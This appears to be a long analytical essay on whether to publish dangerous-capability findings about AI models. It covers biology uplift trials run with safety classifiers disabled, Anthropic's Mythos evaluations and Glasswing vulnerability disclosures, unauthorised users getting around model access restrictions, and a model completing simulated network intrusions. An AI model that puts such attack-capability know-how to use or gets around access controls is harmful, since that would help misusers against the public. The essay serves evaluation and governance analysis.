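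Stage-by-stage analysis is useful outside biology too. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) divides attacks on computer systems into seven steps and considers the risk AI adds at each. A high score on one step does not mean the whole attack has become much easier, because the attacker may have been stuck at a different step.

People often disagree about what would stop a misuser. In biology, many have pointed to a lack of tacit knowledge. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so society should not count on inexperience for protection. If this is right, good planning advice is more dangerous than it would be if every novice were certain to fail at the lab work. The paper draws on about 60 years of collective laboratory experience, which is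 relevant, but experienced scientists may underestimate how hard these skills are to learn.

### A framework from 2024 and what has changed

In early arguments about misuse, researchers would often show that an open-weight model could produce alarming information, and critics would reply that it was already on the internet. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, tried to make these arguments more productive by asking how much risk open models add beyond closed models or older technology. Their framework has six steps, which are easiest to follow with an example such as scam emails tailored to each victim.

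1. **Identify the threat.** Say who would send the emails, what resources they have and how the scam would work.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Scammers already write such emails without open models.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Spam filters stop many of these emails, whoever or whatever wrote them.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** The question is whether open models lead to more successful scams, given the existing risk and defences.
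5. **Ask how easily defences could adapt.** Email providers may be able to improve their filters, perhaps with the help of AI.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** For instance, the conclusion might depend on how quickly the models get cheaper.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse, they found that six were incomplete. Those six did not by themselves demonstrate added risk, though Kapoor and colleagues did not conclude that they were wrong. They also made two preliminary assessments. They judged that open models added considerable risk of sexual images of real people being made without their consent, because the models made these much easier for non-experts to produce. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low.

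The judgement about software flaws now needs revisiting. Kapoor and colleagues assumed in 2024 that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. They were not aware of anyone maliciously using open models to find flaws. OpenAI's Linux exploits and the flaws found with the open-weight GLM-5.3 make those assumptions much less safe, although they do not show that attackers gain more than defenders. It is easy to see what needs rechecking because the framework required Kapoor and colleagues to write their assumptions down.

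Later work has also changed how people use the idea of marginal risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a comparison made at release does not show how much harm an open-weight model could eventually cause, since further training can weaken its safeguards. It proposes agreeing in advance on events that would trigger a new comparison. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects justifying each open-weight release by comparing it with the previous one.

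*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a scenario into separate quantities. It uses historical rates, case studies and expert judgement to estimate what each would be without language models, then estimates what the models add. This lets critics dispute one number instead of the whole conclusion, but historical rates are a poor guide to attacks that have hardly ever happened.

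Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen risks. It also does not provide the evidence needed for its fourth step. In biology, the evidence in 2024 came mostly from studies of whether people could find information or write plans, and Kapoor and colleagues warned that access to information might not be the main barrier. Finding out required testing novices in a laboratory.

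### What the largest laboratory trial found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results of the Active Site trial, whose transcripts Rodriguez and colleagues later re-examined. The trial ran from June to August 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before they were randomly assigned to one of two groups. One group of 76 could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off.

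Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Staff gave them goals but no instructions. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The people who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

The preregistered main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI reducing success by about three quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

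The interval is so wide because very few participants completed the core tasks. The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete them. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

A rough interval calculated from the counts puts the difference in success rates between a loss of about 10 percentage points and a gain of about 7. So it is fairly safe to say that these models did not produce anything like the 22-point gain the researchers had planned for. But the trial can't exclude a doubling of a 6.6% success rate, because that would add less than 7 points.

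The other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was larger and statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average. When the researchers divided the four main laboratory tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

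Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any improvement at 85.5%. They chose this analysis *post hoc*, after the low completion rates had made the planned comparisons uninformative. It is therefore weaker evidence than an analysis planned in advance, but it uses much more of the laboratory data than a comparison of four completions with five.

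Multiplying 1.4 by itself for each stage of a longer project would overstate the improvement. Three stages would give an improvement of nearly three times, but the same model's estimate for the whole core sequence was only 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. One likely reason is that the people who can complete an entire sequence tend to be those who needed the least help.

The upper limit of about 2.6 also applies only to an average over the people and models in the trial. These participants did not get everything they could out of the AI. Of those with access to it, 40% never uploaded an image for it to analyse, and heavier users were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

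The trial left out some stages. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project. The results therefore don't show that a novice could carry out such a project, with or without AI, or that AI would be useless for the missing stages. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

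One result also counts against relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices who had only the internet succeeded. Most people failed at assembling DNA and at producing the virus. Chatbots often gave wrong answers about the DNA, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that newer models have improved in this area. If the newer advice gets people past that stage, uplift could now be considerably higher than in 2025, but it could also stay low if those people then fail to produce the virus.

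Without a repeat of the trial, the available evidence on 2026 models is indirect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested ten people without a scientific background and 47 with one on computer-based biology tasks. One of the tests was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult troubleshooting questions. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices with AI scored 28% on this test and human experts 22%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. The novices were getting much less out of AI than it could do, and would presumably have done better by copying out a strong model's answers.

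Developers have also begun to test models in simulated laboratories. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow, using benign organisms, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own. Such a test is much faster than an eight-week trial and can keep up with new models. But because no person does the physical work, it can't measure the practical failures that made the Active Site trial worth running.

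### Significant uplift below a danger threshold

In June 2026, four months after Hong and colleagues published their largely negative result, Anthropic drew a more worrying conclusion about experts. Its *System Card* (2026) covers two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and was available only to selected partners. Anthropic wrote that "the unsafeguarded Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model did not cross its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

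The two statements are compatible because they concern different thresholds. A model meets Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential, and use them. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having this capability. CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, requires that a model be able to replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. A model can make a team much more likely to succeed without replacing the specialist the team lacks.

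Suppose a team with a world-leading specialist has a 10% chance of developing some new weapon, and an otherwise similar team without one has a 1% chance. A model raises these chances to 20% and 3%. Most people would call that significant, since it doubles one team's chance and triples the other's. But the second team's 3% chance is still far below the 10% it would have had with a specialist, so the model has not replaced a specialist.

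In this example, the expert team gains 10 percentage points and the team without a specialist gains 2. If there are equal numbers of both, most of the added danger comes from making experts better, which a substitution test does not measure. A result below the threshold therefore does not mean that the model provides little uplift. Substitution is still worth measuring, because there may be many more teams without a specialist than with one, and a model that closed the gap would help all of them.

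The strongest sign that Mythos 5 might be close to the threshold came from an exercise with six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

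This result is striking, but it comes from only six teams. If the specialists' knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places about one time in five, so the result is consistent with the model fully substituting for that knowledge but isn't strong evidence for it. All six teams had the model, so the time saved is the graders' estimate, not a measured difference. The teams produced only plans, and nobody tested whether they would work.

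Other exercises pointed the other way. Anthropic had five teams of three use the model to plan catastrophic biological scenarios. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but scrutiny revealed critical gaps in every plan. Across the exercises, the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered truly new, and it sometimes carried out plans despite having detected flaws in them. Users also needed considerable scientific skill to get the best from it. These weaknesses are serious for a novel weapon, which has no published recipe. An expert team can make up for many of them by rejecting bad ideas and correcting errors, which is a good reason to expect more uplift for experts than for the less skilled people who were supposed to replace them.

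These findings are compatible with those of Hong and colleagues, who measured whether novices could complete physical tasks with the models of mid-2025. Anthropic mostly had trained scientists judge written work done with a much newer model. Hong and colleagues' trial has the better comparison group and the more realistic outcome. Anthropic's exercises are closer to the people and the model that matter most in 2026, but they rely heavily on experts' opinions of how much the model helped. Anthropic described the uplift from a weaker model, Sonnet 5, as limited for people who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons, but uncertain for those who already have expertise.

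Although the threshold was not crossed, Anthropic gave Fable 5 new classifiers to restrict access to advanced biology. It judged the catastrophic risk from novel weapons to be low, but higher than for any of its previous models. How much Mythos 5 helps a misuser therefore depends largely on whether he can get the version without safeguards. Anthropic thought a highly sophisticated state might have a significant chance of doing so, for example by stealing the model, but did not believe such states were making this a priority. The published finding gives a state that had not yet considered this a reason to try.

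## What defenders and governments gain by knowing

The finding that might tempt a state to steal Mythos 5 also gave Anthropic a reason to add new filters to the public version. Defenders and governments want capability findings because they hope to make better decisions with them. The *value of information* is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it.

Suppose a regulator must choose between two safeguards for a new model: allowing public release with a filter that blocks dangerous requests, or requiring the developer to sell only to vetted customers. The regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, meaning that it can help with a serious attack and that misusers would get past the filter. Public release would cause 100 units of harm if the model is dangerous and none otherwise. Vetting would prevent that harm, but it would cause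 a loss of 30 units whether or not the model is dangerous, because many honest users would lose a useful tool.

Without a test, the filter has an expected cost of 20 units and vetting costs 30, so the regulator chooses the filter. Now suppose the regulator has a free and perfectly reliable test. One time in five, the test shows that the model is dangerous, and the regulator switches to vetting at a cost of 30. Otherwise it keeps the filter, which then costs nothing. The expected cost falls from 20 to 6, so the test is worth 14 units.

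Real tests are less reliable. If the test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, the expected loss is 11.2 units and the test is worth 8.8 units.

A test is worth nothing if it could not change the decision. In this example, vetting is better only if the chance of danger is above 30%. Suppose a weak test would move the regulator's estimate to either 28% or 12%, with equal probability. The regulator would choose the filter either way, and its expected cost would still be 20. Even a perfect test would be worth nothing to a regulator that had no legal power to require vetting.

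Weak findings can still be worth keeping, because two of them together may shift an estimate enough to change a decision. That decision may also be somebody else's, such as a software maker's. But an evaluator who says a finding has defensive value should be able to name someone who might act differently because of it.

### When knowing more makes things worse

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a rational person who is choosing alone. (Utility is a measure of how good an outcome is for the chooser.) If *a* stands for the acts he could choose and *e* for the results he might see, then

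∑ P(*e*) × max EU(*a* | *e*) ≥ max EU(*a*).

The left side is his expected utility if he looks at the evidence and then picks the best act given what he sees, and the right side is his expected utility if he picks the best act without looking. The left side is never smaller, because someone who has looked can still do what he would have done otherwise, and that act is as good as before when averaged over all the results. Picking the best act for each result is at least as good. The two sides are equal if the same act is best whatever he sees, as it was for the regulator with the weak test.

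Good's result depends on the evidence affecting the outcome only through the chooser's own decision. That assumption fails if other people learn of the evidence and react to it. Suppose that whenever the regulator's perfect test reveals a dangerous model, the news gets out and prompts attempts to steal or copy the model, which cause 80 units of harm even with vetting in place. The test reveals a dangerous model one time in five, so the expected harm is 16 units. The test was otherwise worth only 14 units, so the regulator would have done better not to run it.

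Keeping the result secret would avoid this drawback, but it is hard to act on a finding without revealing it. If a developer suddenly restricts a model to vetted customers, outsiders can guess roughly what it found.

Information can do harm even if nobody wants to misuse it. Jack Hirshleifer gave the classic economic analysis of this in 1971. In a simple example in the same spirit, two farmers live in different valleys, one of which will flood this year. Neither knows which, so they agree to share their harvests equally. If the dry valley yields 100 sacks and the flooded one yields none, each farmer is sure of 50. But suppose an accurate forecast reaches both farmers before they agree to share, and too late to plant anything else. The farmer in the dry valley then has no reason to share. So before the forecast arrives, each farmer faces an even chance of 100 sacks or nothing, which is worse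 than a certain 50 for anyone who depends on the harvest for food.

Hirshleifer also showed that a person who learns something early can profit by trading on it at other people's expense, even if society gains nothing. An AI developer may similarly win customers and investors by announcing that its model has alarming abilities, so its eagerness to announce them is poor evidence that the public benefits.

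### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. Many critics replied with arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find after warning the software's maker. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought the critics were borrowing conclusions from a field where disclosure favors defenders unusually strongly.

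Shevlane and Dafoe first consider how much publication helps attackers. It helps little if attackers would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from each other anyway. It also helps little if they would not read the work, could not understand it, or lack the other things they need to use it. Publication most helps attackers who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone."

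Each part of a publication helps different people. A scientific insight mainly helps skilled groups that were close to reaching it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, since skilled people could write their own from the paper. A trained model helps people who could not afford to train one.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that another researcher will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. This would address cases where each developer justifies its release by citing the previous developer's, but it is demanding advice for an evaluator whose rivals have not agreed to follow it.

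The same two considerations apply to defenders, who gain little from what they already knew or cannot use. Three more matter on their side:

- **People to work on the problem.** Publication helps more if it brings in researchers who would not otherwise have looked for a solution.
- **A solution that works.** Some weaknesses disappear after a small change, while others are part of how a system works. Detecting an attack may be enough to stop it, or the attack may overwhelm any defence.
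- **A way to spread the solution.** A website's owner can fix it for every visitor at once. Other solutions require millions of people to act.

A typical software flaw does well on all three. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically.

By contrast, a flaw in master-key systems that a researcher published in 2003 was hard to fix. He showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and admitted that the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Someone would have had to visit each building and change the locks. For some viruses, there may be no remedy to distribute, since decades of work on HIV have not produced a vaccine. Nuclear engineering is even worse for defenders, because a centrifuge design can help someone make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a shelter.

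Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI misuse to exploit human behaviour particularly often, because AI systems can imitate people. In one case they discuss, criminals used artificial speech to fake a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch and few would want to give up. Software might detect fake voices, but a company would have to monitor its calls and put up with false alarms. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. The team behind Grover, a generator of fake news articles, found that after a detector filtered out the articles it could recognise, the rest were harder to detect.

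They tentatively conclude that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than it does in computer security. The conclusion covers only security and leaves out the economic and scientific benefits of openness, which could outweigh the harm.

It is useful to distinguish software, which can be patched, from people, who can't, but partial remedies for people can still take little effort. A company that learns that voice cloning works, but not how to do it, can require its staff to call back on a known number before they transfer money.

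### What governments and developers can do without a fix

Sometimes the best response to a dangerous capability is to change who can use the model, or on what terms. A finding has *governance value* if it improves such decisions, and it can have this value even if no technical defence exists.

Knowing about a danger most directly affects decisions about release. A developer that learns of the danger in time can keep a model back, choose its customers or add safeguards, none of which is possible once the model is available for download. Findings can also show that a threshold is in the wrong place. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 greatly helps experts without replacing them, which is a reason to ask whether replacing experts is the right test. Laws take longer, but legislators need some evidence about what they are regulating. Public expectations matter too, although their effects are harder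 to trace. People who know what a model can do are more likely to demand precautions from its developer, and to notice if the developer drops them.

*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023) makes perhaps the strongest case for sharing such findings. Christiano had helped set up the team at the Alignment Research Center that tested GPT-4, and he wrote the post at the team's request. The team had just published a description of its work without transcripts or details of the *agents* it had tested (systems that use a language model to carry out a series of steps). Christiano thought the team should eventually share much more.

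Christiano's main argument is that people who underestimate AI systems take too few precautions. How much a developer spends on security depends on how much harm it thinks a stolen model could do. Even a cautious developer can fail if it wrongly believes, for instance, that its model cannot tell a test from the real world. Christiano also expected dangerous capabilities to be a major influence on policy, unless a dramatic accident came first. Once the facts are clear, reckless positions become harder to defend in public. He thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk from AI by "tens of percent".

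He weighed this against the risk of faster AI progress. If people learn that models are better than they had thought, they may invest more and leave less time to prepare. He thought this effect would be fairly small, for several reasons. People who work with language models already know what the models can do, so published evaluations mostly inform outsiders. The companies pushing hardest were already running short of computing power and trained staff, so more enthusiasm would not speed them up much.

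He also thought that faster progress now would be partly offset later, because improving agents early leaves fewer easy improvements for when the stakes are higher. He guessed that speeding up progress by one day now would give back about half a day later, when AI systems are very powerful and a day is worth at least twice as much. If it is worth exactly twice as much, the gain and the loss cancel out. Overall, he made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times the harm from acceleration.

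An evaluator cannot simply apply this ratio to a finding about biological weapons. Christiano was writing mostly about the risk that AI systems take over from humans, and the harm in his estimate is acceleration, not help to misusers. One of his reasons even counts against publishing when the risk is misuse. If published evaluations mostly inform people outside the field, those people may include would-be terrorists, who know less about models than AI researchers do. His argument is a much better reason to tell governments and the public what models can do than to publish details that a misuser could copy.

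### What rivals learn about each other

Christiano's estimate treats faster progress as one overall harm. Developers also learn from published findings where they stand relative to each other, and this can change how careful they are.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* analyses this with a mathematical model in which several actors race to introduce a powerful technology. Each can improve its performance by giving up some safety, but if the technology causes a disaster, all of them suffer. The paper compares races in which nobody knows how capable anyone is, each actor knows only its own capability, or everyone's capability is public.

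Making capabilities public can make companies more careful or less careful, depending on how close they are to their rivals. A company that learns it is far ahead can spend longer on safety, and one that learns it is far behind has little to gain from neglecting it. But two companies that learn they are nearly level may both start skipping tests.

The balance depends on how *decisive* the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance increases the chance of winning. An earlier model, by Armstrong and colleagues in 2016, suggested that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. In the newer model, this is true only when the race is highly decisive. As the race becomes less decisive, the calming effect on unequal rivals eventually outweighs the opposing effect, and public knowledge makes everybody better off.

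Nobody knows how decisive the real race is. It would be very decisive if the first company to automate AI research could pull permanently ahead, but much less so if customers spread their business among several good models. Developers can already see each other's products and benchmark scores, so they may not learn much from one more evaluation. An evaluator who still worries about revealing how developers compare can report that a model has crossed a danger threshold without ranking it against its closest competitors. A government deciding whether to restrict the model usually needs to know about the threshold more than the ranking.

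### How Anthropic handled Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic instead gave access to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

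Anthropic published the model's benchmark scores and the technical details of some flaws that maintainers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from a document. The hash doesn't reveal the document's contents, but Anthropic can use it later to prove that it had already written the document when it published the hash.

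This was in effect a large embargo, close to what Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis would recommend for software. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. The company expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum got around the restriction and gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. They reportedly did not use it for cybersecurity. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was investigating a claim of access through one of its outside vendors.

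The restriction also kept out some people with a good reason to know. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that European authorities had almost no insight into the model while Britain was already testing it. In June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) said the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to get access. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, complained that the agency had spent weeks petitioning a private American company to let it examine a threat to Europe's own infrastructure.

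Governments that did have access could check the developer's claims. The UK AI Security Institute published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Its hardest relevant test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

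The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that nobody yet knew whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. A regulator relying on the April result would have had outdated information within weeks, even though no new model had been announced.

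AISI advised organisations to install updates promptly, control access and keep good logs. They should already have been doing this, so by the standard of the regulator example, the finding was valuable to them only if it got them to act. The effect on policy was clearer. After the Mythos announcement, the White House considered an executive order that would require the government to vet models before release, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*.

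### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The first progress report on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), from 22 May, describes large benefits for some partners. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Anthropic model had helped it find in a previous version. Altogether, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they considered high or critical in severity. These benefits came from giving defenders the model. Announcing the model's capabilities may also have prompted other organisations to scan their own code, but that effect is much harder to measure.

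Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did less well. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic pointed out that most of the reports were recent and that it had probably missed some fixes. It also acknowledged that it was adding to the load on already overworked maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down. By contrast, companies using a weaker public model had fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were working on their own code.

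Later figures are larger but harder to interpret. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that the data came from only 33 organisations, and that more than 9,300 patches had appeared by October. If each patch fixed one flaw, about 7% of the flaws would have been fixed by then.

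The public record of Anthropic's own scanning looks worse. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes out of 37,966 reported findings. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it took its numbers from Anthropic's published data.

Maintainers are not to blame for most of that gap, because they had never received most of the findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) lists 4,866 findings that were reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed. On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the findings reported to them. That percentage may be too low. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed that Anthropic's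 dashboard listed 421 fixes while its detailed ledger listed 202.

Shevlane and Dafoe were right that a typical software flaw is easy to patch. Anthropic reported in May that a serious one took two weeks to patch on average. But Shevlane and Dafoe's argument concerns one flaw at a time, and thousands of reports need attention from the same few people. A report that a maintainer has no time to read changes no decision, so it has no defensive value yet. Meanwhile, the growing file of unfixed flaws becomes more attractive to thieves. Delay can also make a finding worthless. Garrity counted 18 flaws that somebody had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

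### When outsiders cannot check the claim

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and said it was untrue that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also found something odd in the figures and objected that Anthropic would not release the details that might explain it.

Three days later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tried to settle the matter with public evidence. It separated finding a flaw from writing an exploit for it. On an index that combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit-writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations rose to 262% above the 2025 baseline in May, but the organisations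 had also been given a lot of free computing to look for them. Mythos found only one new flaw, of low severity, in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI tools.

So Schneier may be right about finding flaws, but "just not true" is stronger than the public evidence supports. Organisations without access to Mythos can start searching for flaws now if public models find them nearly as well as Mythos does. But if Mythos is much better at writing exploits, everybody has less time to install a patch once a flaw becomes known.

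People who could examine individual findings sometimes disagreed with Anthropic about them. Among flaws whose severity both Anthropic's model and the maintainers had rated, the model's ratings were high or critical for 91.5% and the maintainers' for 51.3%, according to Garrity. Infosecurity Magazine reported that by November curl's lead maintainer had analysed 34 further reports and found that 19 did not describe security flaws. While Anthropic withheld the details of unfixed flaws from the public, for good reasons, only the few people who had received the reports could correct the mistakes in them.

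Biologists had the same difficulty with a botulinum toxin reported in 2013 as type H, whose discoverers withheld its genetic sequence. The laboratories that contradicted the original reports published their results only in 2016. They found that the toxin was a hybrid, with regions similar to types A and F, and that the existing type A antitoxin neutralised it.

A health agency that believed the original report and didn't know of the later tests might have paid for a new antitoxin when it could have relied on the old one. Lewis and colleagues think the worst plausible outcome of publishing the sequence was a new weapon of terror, not a global catastrophe, because even state programmes had struggled to spread toxins widely. They suggest at least limited disclosure may have been better. They would set a higher bar for disclosing the mousepox result, whose misuse could threaten civilisation.

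This is partly hindsight, because nobody knew in 2013 that the old antitoxin worked. Lewis and colleagues say that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, but they add that information which clarifies the hazard is then especially valuable. The other laboratories could provide that information by testing the antitoxin. They needed samples of the bacterium to do so, and its discoverers could have sent those to a few trusted laboratories without publishing the sequence.

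## Who bears the risk and who gets the benefit

Withholding the botulinum toxin's sequence made a new weapon slightly less likely, but it also left doctors unsure for longer whether the old antitoxin would work. Potential victims of the weapon benefited, patients may have been harmed, and neither group had any say in the decision. A sum of everyone's benefits and harms does not show who receives which.

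Findings about AI systems also affect groups differently. An evaluator may gain a reputation and more funding, but risks losing access to the developer's next model if the developer dislikes the report. The developer gets a chance to fix its product, but may lose sales or have to delay a release. Its customers learn what they are relying on, but may lose a useful feature if the developer blocks it. Defenders can prepare if the reports are accurate and not too numerous.

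Whether the finding makes the public safer or puts it in more danger depends on whether defenders or misusers act on it first. People in places with weak defences have the most to lose. A criminal can read a report anywhere on the day it appears, but a clinic with ten-year-old software and no technical staff may never make the repair it recommends. Private disclosure doesn't necessarily help these people, because somebody has to choose who hears first. Even the EU's cybersecurity agency had to ask for weeks to get access to Claude Mythos Preview.

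### How a decider's own stake affects the decision

Suppose that publishing a finding does total good *B* and total harm *H*. The public as a whole gains if *B* is larger than *H*. But an evaluator who receives a fraction *s* of the good and bears a fraction *t* of the harm gains whenever

*s* × *B* > *t* × *H*.

If an evaluator receives 10% of the good from publishing, as reputation and funding, and bears 0.1% of the harm, he gains from publishing even when it does almost a hundred times as much harm as good. Most evaluators are not this selfish, but this imbalance will tend to make them err toward publishing when a case is close.

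A developer embarrassed by a finding has an incentive to withhold it, even when publication would help outsiders far more than it would harm them. Suppose publication would do 100 units of good and 20 of harm, and the developer would receive 5% of each, for a net gain of 4 units. If it would also lose 10 units of sales to its competitors, publishing would leave it 6 units worse off. It can always justify withholding the finding by saying that it is too hazardous to share.

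The same company may be too eager to announce that its model is very good at finding software flaws and too reluctant to disclose that a simple trick defeats the model's safeguards.

One remedy is to take some decisions away from the people who have a stake in them. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, describes how, in 2014, the U.S. government paused funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous, and began a wider review of their risks and benefits. Governments have interests of their own, but a funding agency depends less on the success of any particular experiment than the laboratory proposing it does.

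### What research ethics leaves out

Research ethics rules may protect outsiders less than readers expect. The main US regulation, the *Common Rule*, covers research on human participants that federal agencies carry out or support. An *institutional review board*, a committee that approves such studies, must check that the risks to participants are reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and to the importance of the knowledge the study may produce.

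Under section 111 of the rule, a board assessing risk "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as the effect of research on public policy (eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations).

Under the Common Rule, a review board counts the importance of the knowledge in a study's favour but disregards the harm people might later do with it. A board reviewing a trial of whether chatbots help novices with virology would consider the value of the findings and the chance that a participant has a laboratory accident, but not the chance that a stranger misuses the published results. If the evaluators instead ran a benchmark with no human participants, the Common Rule would not require a board to review it.

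There is a sensible reason for the exclusion: review boards have little expertise in predicting how society will use a result, and if they could reject studies on this ground, some would block research because they disliked the policies it might support. But nobody else is required to consider how a result will be used. Federal policy on dangerous biology partly fills this gap, but the 2026 version does not cover most purely computational research.

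A study can also harm outsiders before anyone applies its results. In a controlled infection study, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, who might then pass a potentially fatal infection to their neighbours. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* notes that U.S. standards set no specific limits on risks to people outside a study and do not require their consent. It cites Holly Fernandez Lynch's observation that this is hard to reconcile with the apparent moral equality of participants and bystanders.

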